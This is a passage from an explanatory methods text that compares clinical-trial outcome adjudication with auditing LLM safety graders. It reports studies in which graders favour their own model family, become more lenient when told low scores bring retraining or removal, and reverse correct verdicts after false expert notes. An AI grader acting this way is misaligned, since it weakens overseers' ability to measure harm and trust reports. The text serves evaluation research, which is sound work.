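The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they tested panels under different conditions. The medical jury could compare each diagnosis with an expert's answer, nobody was trying to deceive it, and its models were much stronger than the four safety graders. Safety evaluators rarely have a reference answer for each reply, but they can give graders other help, such as a detailed rubric and examples labelled by experts. Choosing graders from different developers is also sensible, but the medical jury's models came from three companies and still made many of the same severe errors. Before relying on a panel, evaluators should use human-labelled outputs to check whether its majority vote performs better than its best member.

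## Which cases the reviewers see

A panel can correct only the cases that reach it. In many trials, the committee receives a file only when the site investigator believes that an event has occurred. The committee can overrule that judgment, but if the investigator sees no event, the patient is analyzed as having had none and the committee never reviews the case. Kahan and colleagues call this the two-stage approach. It is popular because most patients in most trials have no event, and the committee doesn't have to read their files.

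### What the first stage loses

Under the two-stage approach, a case counts as an event only if both the investigator and the committee say so. A non-event therefore enters the count only if both make a mistake. If their mistakes are unrelated, the false-positive rates multiply:

φ(two-stage) = φ(site) × φ(committee)

A true event has to pass both stages, which happens with probability (1 − θ(site)) × (1 − θ(committee)). The false-negative rate is one minus that product:

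θ(two-stage) = θ(site) + θ(committee) − θ(site) × θ(committee)

The committee can remove the investigators' false alarms, but any real events it wrongly rejects add to those the investigators missed. The first three rows below use error rates from one of Kahan and colleagues' simulated scenarios. The last row is an invented variant in which investigators refer 98% of events and 30% of non-events to the committee.

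| Who decides | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator alone | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Committee, every case | 5% | 5% | 0.90 |
| Committee, reported events only | 0.5% | 24% | 0.76 |
| Committee, everything not ruled out | 1.5% | 6.9% | 0.92 |

At these rates, reviewing only reported events is better than having no committee but clearly worse than sending the committee everything. It would match full review only if investigators missed fewer than about 4.7% of events. Kahan and colleagues see a contradiction in setting up a committee because the investigators' judgement is in doubt, then accepting that judgement without question whenever they report no event.

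They add that the two kinds of error are equally harmful. This is true for the absolute difference between two arms, but less so for the ratio, which many trials report. Suppose a treatment halves the event rate from 10% to 5%. A committee that judged every patient with the error rates above would record 14% and 9.5%, a ratio of 0.68. The two-stage approach would record 8.1% and 4.3%, a ratio of 0.53, and the trial would need about a fifth fewer patients for the same power. Kahan and colleagues simulated event rates of 41% to 50%, where false positives matter less. But a real committee would rarely find a heart attack in the file of a patient who had nothing wrong, so assuming a 5% false-positive rate across all patients probably makes full review look worse than it is.

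The results also depend on the assumption that investigators and committees make unrelated errors. If they tend to make errors on the same cases, the committee removes fewer false positives than the formula predicts and adds fewer false negatives. The false-negative rate in the third row could then be as low as 20%, but no lower, because the committee cannot recover cases the investigators left out.

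Kahan and colleagues propose that investigators pass on every case except those they can definitely rule out as events, rather than only the cases they believe are events (last row of the table). If 10% of patients have events, the committee then reads about 37% of the files and does slightly better than if it had read them all. This remedy fails if investigators are often wrong about which cases they can rule out.

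### How trials look for unreported events

A trial can also search its own data for possible events instead of relying on investigators to report them. PURSUIT did this by computer, and more than half of the heart attacks that the committee confirmed came from that search. Mahaffey and colleagues point out that a committee that reviews only reported events can lower the investigators' count but never raise it.

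The data items that send a case to the committee are called triggers, and some depend more than others on a doctor having noticed the event. *Cardiovascular safety with linagliptin in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* describes trials in which the committee received every death and every adverse event that matched a list of standard terms for heart and brain disorders. *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes* describes a similar search in addition to the investigators' own reports. Both searches can catch a heart attack that a doctor filed under the wrong heading, but not one that the doctor never recorded. Laboratory values are a better safeguard because they are recorded however the doctor interprets them. *Mortality following myocardial infarction among HIV-infected persons*, a study of patients in routine care, used raised cardiac markers in the blood,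 diagnoses and procedure records as triggers.

Hata, Arima and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*, report what a records search added in ADVANCE, a trial of blood pressure and blood sugar treatment in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Throughout the trial, staff searched all recorded serious events and follow-up visits for outcomes that investigators had missed or misfiled. They also checked blood creatinine and urine albumin for signs of unreported kidney disease.

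| Outcome | Reported by investigators | Confirmed by committee | Added by committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any main outcome (patients) | 2,443 | 2,077 | 48 |
| Non-fatal heart attack | 399 | 306 | 3 |
| Non-fatal stroke | 576 | 419 | 4 |
| Cardiovascular death | 487 | 447 | 95 |
| New or worsening kidney disease | 606 | 512 | 10 |
| New or worsening eye disease | 852 | 681 | 0 |

The search added 48 patients to the main outcome, 2.3% of the final total. Most of the added events were deaths that the investigators had reported but attributed to another cause or an unknown one. There were 95 such deaths but only 48 extra patients, presumably because many who died had already had another qualifying event. Treatment effects hardly changed. Blood pressure treatment reduced the main outcome by 8% according to the investigators and 9% according to the committee, and blood sugar treatment reduced it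 by 8% and 10% respectively.

ADVANCE's investigators identified 98% of the patients its committee judged to have had a main outcome, while PURSUIT's identified 42% of the heart attacks its committee found. Part of the difference is surely real, because PURSUIT's patients were already in hospital with heart trouble, where a small enzyme rise is easy to dismiss. Hata and colleagues also note how hard the diagnosis is in that setting. But PURSUIT also searched more thoroughly for missed heart attacks, collecting enzyme results for every patient. ADVANCE could check every patient for kidney problems in this way, but for strokes and heart attacks it relied largely on what the sites had submitted. When a search finds few missed events, there may have been few to find, or the search may have been unable to find them.

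The same doubt applies to the most laborious search in this literature. RECORD compared the diabetes drug rosiglitazone with older drugs, and doctors and patients knew which drug each patient was taking. In 2010, after criticism that the trial might have missed events, the FDA required the trial's sponsor, GlaxoSmithKline, to commission a re-evaluation. *Methodology of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Lopes, Dickerson and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Duke Clinical Research Institute carried it out. A computer program scanned the trial database and found 2,052 suspected heart attacks and 468 suspected strokes. Coordinators then read all the paper documents and found 49 more suspected heart attacks and 28 more suspected strokes. Finally, a physician re-read the documents of a random 5% of the patients in whom the coordinators had found nothing.

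*Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports that physicians judged 1,896 suspected heart attacks and strokes after removing duplicates and false leads. They added 11 heart attacks and 11 strokes to the original committee's count, or one event for every 86 cases judged, and removed three heart attacks and seven strokes. The hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke rose from 0.93 to 0.95.

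These results rule out much carelessness with the recorded events, but according to the re-evaluation's own report, the number of events the sites never recorded is unknown. The website NEJM CardioExchange reported a sharper objection from the cardiologist Steven Nissen, who argued that Duke could judge only what GSK had supplied from an unblinded trial. It also reported that the FDA's documents mostly supported the re-evaluation, although one official, Thomas Marciniak, considered the underlying data completely unreliable.

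Unblinded reporting is a particular problem because investigators may report a larger share of events in one arm than in the other. Suppose 10% of patients in each arm have an event, and investigators report 95% of the events in one arm and 80% in the other. Even a fully blinded committee that made no errors would then count event rates of 9.5% and 8%, although the true rates are equal. Something like this may have happened in a trial of implanted heart monitors. *Arrhythmia monitoring and outcome after myocardial infarction (BIO|GUARD-MI)* reports that the trial's safety board saw more adverse events among patients with a monitor and thought the most likely cause was fuller reporting in that group. To prevent this kind of bias, Duke's charter for RECORD barred anyone who might know a patient's treatment from filtering suspected events.

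A broad search for missed cases gives reviewers more to read and also brings in more doubtful ones. When Mahaffey and colleagues left out PURSUIT's 98 disputed heart attacks, the drug's benefit looked slightly larger and the P value fell from 0.042 to 0.021. They suspected that small enzyme rises had diluted the real effect. A broad search therefore needs a definition strict enough to deal with the doubtful cases it finds.

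### When people check only the flags

Some trials now use software for the first stage of adjudication, which makes them similar to an AI evaluation. *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* (Pedersen, Stengaard and colleagues, 2018) describes a plan to do this in a Danish trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks. A program picks out suspected events from national registries, laboratory systems and medical records, and only these go to the committee of cardiologists. Where the records are thorough enough, the program also gives the verdict, and the committee checks at least 10% of those verdicts.

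An AI evaluation has a two-stage design when people review only the outputs that the grader flagged. The invented grader from earlier sections misses 20% of unsafe outputs and flags 5% of safe ones. If the human reviewers make each kind of error 5% of the time, then by the formulas above, the combined process misses 24% of unsafe outputs and wrongly counts 0.25% of safe ones as unsafe. When 10% of outputs are unsafe, the grader alone overestimates the rate at 12.5%, and adding human review produces an underestimate of 7.8%.

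A developer who announces that experts checked every flagged output may have done careful work, but all the corrections ran in the developer's favour.

In what statisticians call partial verification, whether a case gets a reference label depends on its test result. Labels on flagged outputs alone, such as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, give a grader's precision but not its sensitivity. Sensitivity calculated from them would be 100% for any grader, because the sample leaves out every harmful output the grader missed.

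### Ten thousand transcripts

Suppose a grader reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 200. Reviewers label a random 100 of the flagged transcripts and find 70 unsafe. They also label a random 300 of the 9,800 that the grader passed and find 3 unsafe.

The two samples have very different coverage, so pooling their labels requires weighting. Each labelled transcript also represents unlabelled ones in its group, so its weight is the size of the group divided by the number labelled.

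| Group | Transcripts | Labelled | Unsafe in sample | Weight | Estimated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 70 | 2 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 300 | 3 | 32.7 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 73 | | 238 |

The grader caught about 140 of 238 unsafe transcripts, a sensitivity of 59%. Without the weights, it would seem to have caught 70 of 73, or 96%.

The problem is again hard to see from the agreement rate. The grader was right about roughly 140 unsafe transcripts and 9,702 safe ones, or 98.4% of the total. A grader that never flags anything would score almost as high, at 97.6%.

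The grader's raw failure rate is 2.0%, and the weighted estimate is 2.4%. If the evaluators had reviewed only the flagged transcripts and removed the false alarms, they would have published 1.4%.

These estimates depend heavily on three transcripts. The 95% interval for three in 300 is 0.2% to 2.9%, so the grader missed between 20 and 284 unsafe transcripts, and its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 33% to 87%. This treats the 140 as exact, but allowing for its uncertainty would widen the range only a little. The audit shows that the grader probably misses a good deal of the harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

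A single disputed label also changes the estimated sensitivity a lot. The estimate would be 68% with two unsafe transcripts in the sample of 300 and 52% with four. A reviewer who wrongly calls 1% of safe transcripts unsafe would be expected to flag three in 300 even if the grader had missed nothing. It is well worth having a second and third person read each apparent miss. With only three to read, this adds very little work, though it is itself a small two-stage review and will sometimes reject a real miss.

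For measuring sensitivity, the best division of 400 labels would be about 25 flagged transcripts and 375 unflagged. The split used here includes too many flagged transcripts, and most evaluators would probably have labeled more flagged transcripts than unflagged ones, because that is where the unsafe ones are. The best split would bring only a modest gain, reducing the typical error in the estimated number of misses from about 55 to 49. Reviewers would still have to read about 100 unflagged transcripts to find one miss.

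Reviewers who read unflagged transcripts can also note harms that the rubric does not cover. *Methods for safety and endpoint ascertainment* describes how Duke staff went back through cases that committees had rejected as trial outcomes, looking for other harms. In two trials, about 0.2% of the rejected cases were serious, unexpected side effects that nobody had otherwise reported, and another 1.5% were serious but expected. That is a low yield for a dedicated search, but noting such harms adds little work when a reviewer is already reading the transcript.

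### Second graders and other triggers

Triggers reduce the work of finding misses by dividing the unflagged transcripts into a small suspicious group and a large unsuspicious one. A second grader can serve as the trigger if evaluators set it to flag generously, since it only selects transcripts for people to read.

Suppose a second grader picks out 500 of the 9,800 unflagged transcripts, and these include 80 of the 98 misses. Reviewers who can label 300 transcripts could read 100 of the 500 and 200 of the other 9,300. They would find about 16 misses in the first group, or one for every six transcripts read. Each label has a weight of 5 in the first group and 46.5 in the second. The typical error in the estimated number of misses falls to about 33, compared with 55 for a simple sample of 300. A simple sample would need more than 800 labels to do as well.

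Skipping the 200 transcripts from the large group would bring back partial verification at the second grader's stage, even though those transcripts will usually contain no misses. The overlapping errors described in the previous section suggest that the second grader may miss many of the same transcripts as the first, so it might flag only 10 of the 98 misses. Evaluators who read only what it flagged would then calculate that the first grader caught 140 of 150 unsafe transcripts, a sensitivity of 93% instead of 59%. Duke's re-reading of 5% of the patients without a trigger guards against this error.

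The best triggers probably don't depend on a language model's judgment. An agent's log of the files it deleted or the messages it sent is the closest equivalent to an enzyme value, because it exists whether or not a grader found the transcript worrying. Simple rules help with known weaknesses. For example, the hospital-password email from the first section opened with a refusal, and a rule that flags every refusal followed by more than a hundred words would have sent it to a person. If the grader returns a score, evaluators can also apply Kahan and colleagues' remedy by sending people everything that is not clearly safe, as well as everything above the cut-off.

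AI evaluators have a large advantage over the people who re-examined RECORD. No later search can find a heart attack that no hospital documented, but an evaluation script can save every prompt, reply and tool call, so the only obstacle to finding the grader's misses is the amount of reading required. That amount grows quickly as models improve. If the grader had missed one unsafe transcript in every 1,000 it passed, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 74% of the time, and the unread transcripts could still include dozens.

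## What reviewers and graders must not know

Staff who prepare a case file for an adjudication committee remove anything that shows which treatment the patient received. Many trials also withhold the investigator's verdict. Either could sway a reviewer in a borderline case.

Suppose an open trial compares two blood thinners, one that patients inject at home and one that they swallow. A patient from the injection group arrives in hospital with weakness on one side of the body, and the committee has to decide whether it was a stroke. Staff black out the drug's name, the dose and the pharmacy records. They also need to look for clues such as a nurse's remark about bruises on the abdomen, where people usually inject, and check whether the file contains a blood test that doctors order only for patients on the tablet. They will probably miss something now and then in files of a hundred pages. They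 can also remove too much, because the bruises would be evidence if the committee had to decide whether the patient had bled.

The investigator's verdict is even harder to hide, because a discharge summary usually includes a diagnosis. Reviewers can also infer the verdict if the committee receives only reported events, since an investigator must have thought each case was an event. PURSUIT's computer search largely avoided this problem, because investigators had reported a heart attack in only 15% of the files it produced.

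Some trials skip blinded assessment even when they could use it. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, reviewed trials that four leading medical journals published in 2010. Of 125 open trials whose main outcome needed an assessor, 26% reported an assessor blind to treatment, 22% had an unblinded assessor and 51% did not report whether the assessor was blind. Independent assessors were blind in 15 of 21 trials, but the patient's own doctors or carers were blind in only 6 of 25. Even in a double-blind trial, patients and doctors may guess the treatment from its side effects, and Kahan, Rehal and Cro note that trials rarely test for this.

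### How much unblinded assessors change a result

Researchers measure the effect of blinding in two ways. Within-trial comparisons use trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, so only the assessors differ. Between-trial comparisons use separate trials of similar treatments, some with blinded assessors and some without. They include many more trials, but the trials without blinding may have other weaknesses that also exaggerate benefits.

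Both methods usually produce a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in the two arms, and a value below 1 favours the treatment if the event is harmful. The ratio of odds ratios divides the unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one, so it is below 1 when unblinded assessors see a larger benefit.

In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) report a ratio of odds ratios (unblinded to blinded assessors) of 0.64 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96) for yes/no outcomes that depend on judgement. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would find about 0.51, so a 20% reduction in the odds would appear as a reduction of about 49%. The estimate comes from one within-trial study by Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and co-authors, and its interval also allows for a very small bias. Hróbjartsson's group later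 found a ratio of hazard ratios of 0.73 for time-to-event outcomes, an exaggeration of 27%.

Later work points to a smaller bias. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled the research on yes/no outcomes. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared drug side effects between trials.

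| Source | Comparison | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitre and colleagues | Within trials | 83 | 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, adjusted for other differences | 397 | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) |
| Xu and colleagues | Between trials, drug harms | 858 | 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07) |

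The within-trial result deserves the most weight. The adjusted figure comes from a single study, and its interval is wide enough to include a modest bias in either direction.

The result for drug harms is harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues suggest that patients and doctors had often already decided what to report, leaving little for an assessor to change. Some trials may have blinded assessors for benefits but not for harms. The analysis also counted trials that gave no information on blinding as unblinded. If many of those trials did blind their assessors, the comparison would understate any real effect.

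When patients were not blinded, the ratio was 0.68 (0.53 to 0.88), meaning that those trials found less harm from the drug. It was also 0.68 when doctors and carers were not blinded. Blinding a committee does not correct this biased reporting. That may be part of why Ndounga Diakou and colleagues found no average difference between committees and onsite assessors, although some of the onsite assessors were also blinded to treatment.

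### Telling a grader whose work it is

AI evaluators can easily run the stronger kind of comparison by giving a grader the same output twice and changing only the information about that output in the prompt.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how authorship labels affect the scores given by ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, and the models then scored one another's choices on a 7-point scale. The prompt described each set either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model, and half of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the choice. Six of the ten models both raised their scores for sets labelled as their own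 and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's.

When the team repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.1.

Real model names can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's writing scored 60% under its true name and 18% when labeled as Gemini. Evaluators can't rely on a grader's explanation to reveal this bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that graders most preferred text attributed to an expert, followed by a person and then a language model, but their written reasons never mentioned the labels. Some tasks seem less vulnerable. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels had little effect on language models looking for logical fallacies.

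None of these experiments involved grading safety, but removing the model's name takes almost no work. A script can strip it from file names, metadata and system prompts, and from replies in which the model introduces itself.

The experimental condition is harder to hide from graders and auditors. Lin and colleagues compared their defence with AdaShield, which adds instructions to each request telling the model to answer "I am sorry" if the request is harmful. A grader or auditor who sees those words repeatedly may work out which replies were produced with AdaShield, much as a doctor may recognise a drug from its side effects. Deleting the apology would remove part of the evidence that the model refused.

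### Self-preference without a label

Graders can favour their own output even when it isn't labelled as theirs. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes each test. When GPT-5 graded its own programs, it wrongly marked 38% of failed tests as passed. For programs by unrelated models, the average was 1.9%.

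Some of this twentyfold gap could come from the difficulty of the cases. A strong programmer's mistakes are subtle, and 65% of GPT-5's failed tests were in a group that graders in general often misjudged. When the comparison was only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong programmer, the ratio was 6.2. It fell only slightly, to 5.5 (95% interval 3.1 to 12.8), when limited to the 209 tests that both models had failed, so the choice of tests explains little of that ratio. But GPT-5 was an extreme case, since ten of the twelve graders had overall ratios between 0.8 and 2.2.

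*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a more general form of this objection, that early studies confused self-preference with real differences in quality. The blind part of the experiment by Chae and colleagues supports it. Seven of the ten models gave their own choices higher average scores, but the preference disappeared when the team adjusted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each grader. The main analysis excluded two graders that gave nearly everything the same scores, and the preference remained when they were included. Another analysis kept all ten graders, let the effect vary by grader, and found no significant preference.

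The two studies may disagree because the story choices contained no writing by the models, so there was no style to recognise. Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that recognition plays a role. Among nine open models grading code, the ratio was 1.88 for programs the grader identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. However, a grader may be more likely to call a program its own when the program looks correct, so this doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias.

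In a safety evaluation, a grader with self-preference would miss more unsafe outputs from its own model family. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of prompts, and a grader with 95% specificity catches 62% of failures by the model from its own family and 98% of failures by the other, as GPT-5's figures for code would imply. The evaluation would report a failure rate of 10.7% for the first model and 14.3% for the second. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes this arrangement as a conflict of interest. The obvious alternative is a grader from another developer. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of graders from several developers reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

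### Telling a grader what depends on its verdict

A trial committee normally doesn't learn whether its next decision could cause the drug to fail. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, April 2026) tested what happens when a grader receives the equivalent information. The study used 1,520 replies of four kinds: safe answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals and openly harmful ones. Three graders judged every reply as safe or unsafe under four system prompts. One prompt didn't mention consequences. The other three each included one consequence: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal from use, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

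The subtly harmful replies showed the largest changes. The table gives the share of the replies that each grader called unsafe. The replies were to requests from two safety benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Grader | No consequences | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| HarmBench | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
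| HarmBench | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| WildGuard | Qwen2.5-72B | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| WildGuard | DeepSeek-V3 | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

All three graders became more lenient on HarmBench, by up to 9.8 percentage points. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 did so under every prompt. The paper reports average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across all reply types on these two benchmarks, but its detailed results give only 0.3 to 2.6. In those results, graders were more lenient than under the neutral prompt in 46 of 72 comparisons, stricter in 16 and unchanged in 10. The shift towards leniency is probably real, though smaller than the reported averages.

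The cause is less clear. Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make graders stricter, and suggest that any mention of high stakes makes a model avoid conflict. But they did not test a prompt with an irrelevant extra sentence, so the added length alone might have changed the verdicts. Some graders also flagged fewer safe replies on HarmBench, which looks more like a general reluctance to flag than a specific failure to recognize harm.

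They also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. Finding none at all is odd, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a model discussing harmful instructions would probably use occasionally. The search may have failed, which is worth checking before concluding that the influence doesn't show in the reasoning.

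If evaluators use the same prompt for every model, much of the leniency will affect all the models alike. The larger risk is in comparing two evaluations when only one grading prompt mentions a release decision. Graders don't need this information to apply a rubric, so evaluators should leave it out of the prompt.

### Telling a grader what someone else decided

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested the closest equivalent of showing a committee the investigator's verdict in *Grounded but Not Immune*. Their four graders judged whether an AI agent had completed a task, and could run code or query databases to check. Each grader judged each case three times without any hint, then three more times with a note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts, depending on the grader and the type of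 task.

Some of those reversals would have happened anyway, because graders vary between runs and the team counted only cases that started out correct. Taking the majority of three runs should keep their share fairly small.

The graders often had the right evidence. In one example, the agent had to move 200 rows, and the grader confirmed that all 200 had arrived but then deferred to the "expert" and failed the agent. For the two Claude models in the test, 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals followed this pattern. They also changed their verdicts more often after longer investigations.

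A confident claim from an expert influenced verdicts most, and one from an earlier AI grader influenced them least, though still substantially. Even a remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the case reversed about one correct verdict in ten. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a similar influence from earlier scores, although these were set at random and carried no information about the answer. Evaluators who use a second grader to check the first should therefore keep the first verdict out of the second grader's prompt. Brown and colleagues tried simpler safeguards that left the note in place. These reduced the harmful reversals but also discarded some helpful corrections.

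### Hiding the model from human auditors

Human reviewers may need blinding more than automated graders do. In *Label Over Logic?*, participants all read the same comments containing logical fallacies, but different groups saw different labels for who had written them. Participants were more easily misled when the label said a human had written the comment, with or without AI help. They spent less time on those comments but felt just as confident.

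People may still guess the source when it is hidden, and even a wrong guess can affect their ratings. Readers in *LLM or Human?* (2026) could not reliably tell how much a language model had contributed to a research summary. Yet they rated summaries as more engaging and concise when they believed a person had written them, and as clearer and more thorough when they believed a model had.

These experiments compared people with AI, not one AI model with another. Auditors who work for a developer and know that a reply comes from its next product have a stronger reason to be lenient, but nobody seems to have tested this directly. Removing the model's name is easy, so it makes sense to do it without waiting for such an experiment.

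### Hiding the grader's verdict from human auditors

Auditors who are shown the grader's label to save time may adopt it, which would inflate the grader's measured performance. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this effect with 410 people who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model and often adopted them. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the reference, the model's measured performance rose significantly.

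The suggestions did not save time. People working alone on the main set of quotations spent 54 seconds on each, and those with GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident. They failed the built-in comprehension checks about as often as those working alone, so ordinary quality control would not have detected the influence.

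This could distort an audit of the invented grader from earlier, which missed 20 of 100 unsafe outputs and wrongly flagged 45 of 900 safe ones. If auditors who can see its verdicts accept 40% of those they would otherwise have disagreed with, they will approve 8 of the misses and 18 of the false alarms.

| Measure | Auditors cannot see the verdict | Auditors see the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 89% |
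| Specificity | 95% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Failure rate from auditors' labels | 10% | 11% |

The grader has not improved at all. Every correction based on these labels would also move towards the grader's own 12.5%.

Some teams accept this risk to save effort. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's labels for 40 pieces of text and then labelled without seeing them. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so they labelled another 160 pieces with the model's labels visible. That may be reasonable for producing labels, but in an audit of the model's accuracy, even a slight rise in agreement may be the bias that blinding is supposed to prevent.

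Four of the five validation studies compared earlier hid the grader's verdict. Auditors can still infer it if they receive only flagged outputs, or all the flagged ones first, so evaluators should mix flagged and unflagged outputs in random order and not reveal the proportions. If the grader's explanation might help with a technical case, auditors can record their own label first, then read the explanation and record any change separately. Evaluators then measure the grader's accuracy against the first label, although the second may be a better verdict on the case.

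### Testing whether blinding held

The usual test of blinding is to ask people to guess what they were not told. Xu and colleagues found only 11 trials in their large database that reported how often patients or doctors guessed the treatment correctly. The median rate of correct guesses was 59% in the treated groups and about 50% in the control groups, but individual trials ranged from 11% to 86%.

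An auditor could likewise label 200 replies, half from each of two models, and guess the source of each one after labelling it. Guessing at random would give about 100 correct answers, and 115 or more only about 2% of the time. An auditor may score high without recognising either model's style, because someone who has heard that model A is safer may attribute every refusal to A and often be right. Evaluators can check for this by scoring the guesses separately for refusals and harmful replies. They should also test whether the guesses predict the labels, since the readers in *LLM or Human?* were influenced by beliefs that were often wrong.

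A source can also be identifiable without biasing anyone. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, a simple statistical classifier traced story choices to the right model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, although the choices contained none of the models' own wording. The graders still showed no clear self-preference when the choices were unlabelled.

A more direct test is to vary the information at random. Evaluators can run the grader on the same outputs with the true model name, a false name and no name, and count how many verdicts change. They can also tell different human auditors that the same reply came from different models, and explain the deception afterwards.

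Evaluators still can't remove style without changing the text. Chae and colleagues had a separate model rewrite all their research proposals in a uniform style before grading. In a safety evaluation, the rewriting model might soften a harmful reply or refuse to reproduce it, removing the event evaluators are trying to count. Rewriting is therefore safer as a check on a small sample, with a person confirming that the harmful content remains. If the gap between two models shrinks after rewriting, style probably affected the grades, and evaluators need to estimate the grader's error rates separately for each model.

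## How often expert reviewers err and whether it changes trial results

Reviewers who don't know which treatment a patient received still disagree with the site doctors, with one another and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Anyone evaluating AI against expert labels needs to know how much of that disagreement is error. A trial sponsor paying for a review committee also wants to know how often the committee changes the trial's result.

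### How much reviewers disagree

In cancer trials, doctors compare repeated scans to judge whether tumours have grown (progression) or shrunk (response). In *Setting the standard*, Goldmacher, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) compared two sets of these judgements from 39 trials of the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab. Most of the team work or have worked for Merck, the drug's maker. Site investigators made one set of judgements, and the other came from blinded independent central review. In that process, two radiologists who do not know which treatment the patient received read the scans separately, and a third settles any disagreements.

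The site and the centre disagreed about whether the cancer had progressed in 17.7% of 20,908 patients. The rate ranged from 11.8% in melanoma to 22.8% in liver cancer. Only the site recorded progression in about two-thirds of these disagreements, or roughly 12% of all patients. Only the centre recorded it in the other 6%.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because site doctors and central reviewers see different evidence. A site doctor who sees an ambiguous new spot on the liver may also know that the patient's liver enzymes have just risen, while the central radiologist has only the scan. Only the melanoma trials gave central reviewers any clinical information, namely skin tumours found on examination. Melanoma also had the lowest discordance and was one of only two cancers in which central reviewers recorded progression more often than site doctors did.

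Discordance on confirmed response was lower, at 12.2% overall, but it varied more, from 5.4% in liver cancer to 20.0% in cervical cancer. Goldmacher and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the low response rate in liver cancer. Only 15% of liver cancer patients had a response, against 61% in cervical cancer, so there were fewer borderline cases. The response rate does not seem to explain the whole gap, though, because agreement would still differ after correcting for chance. If the discordant cases split evenly between site and centre, as they roughly did across all cancers, Cohen's kappa would be about 0.79 for liver cancer and 0.58 for cervical cancer.

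The team advises against setting a single acceptable discordance rate. A 22% discordance rate on progression would be normal in a liver cancer trial but nearly twice the usual rate in melanoma. A single agreement target for every category of harmful output has the same flaw.

Heart failure trials show similar variation. In the seven trials that Wandel and colleagues studied, with 46,691 patients, committees confirmed between 61.6% and 88.0% of the heart failure hospitalisations that investigators reported, and between 87.9% and 99.2% of the cardiovascular deaths. The confirmation rate for hospitalisations was lowest in a diabetes trial but almost as low, at 62.2%, in a chronic heart failure trial, so over-reporting by investigators outside cardiology may not explain the low rates. These figures measure the investigators' precision but not their sensitivity, because they don't include events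 that investigators failed to report.

Reviewers agree much less when they have to judge causes. The ENOS trial tested a skin patch that lowers blood pressure after a stroke. Its investigators rated how likely it was that the treatment had caused each serious adverse event, on a five-step scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* (Godolphin, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) reports that a blinded adjudicator gave the same rating as the investigators for only 56% of 1,452 events. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.31. They agreed on the medical diagnosis for 88% of the same events, with a kappa of 0.85.

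Most disputes about cause were minor, since 479 of the 644 were between "definitely not" and "unlikely". Merging the five ratings into two raised agreement to 99%, but mainly because almost every event then counted as "no". Investigators thought the treatment had probably or definitely caused 27 events, and adjudicators thought so of 17, including 12 of the investigators' 27.

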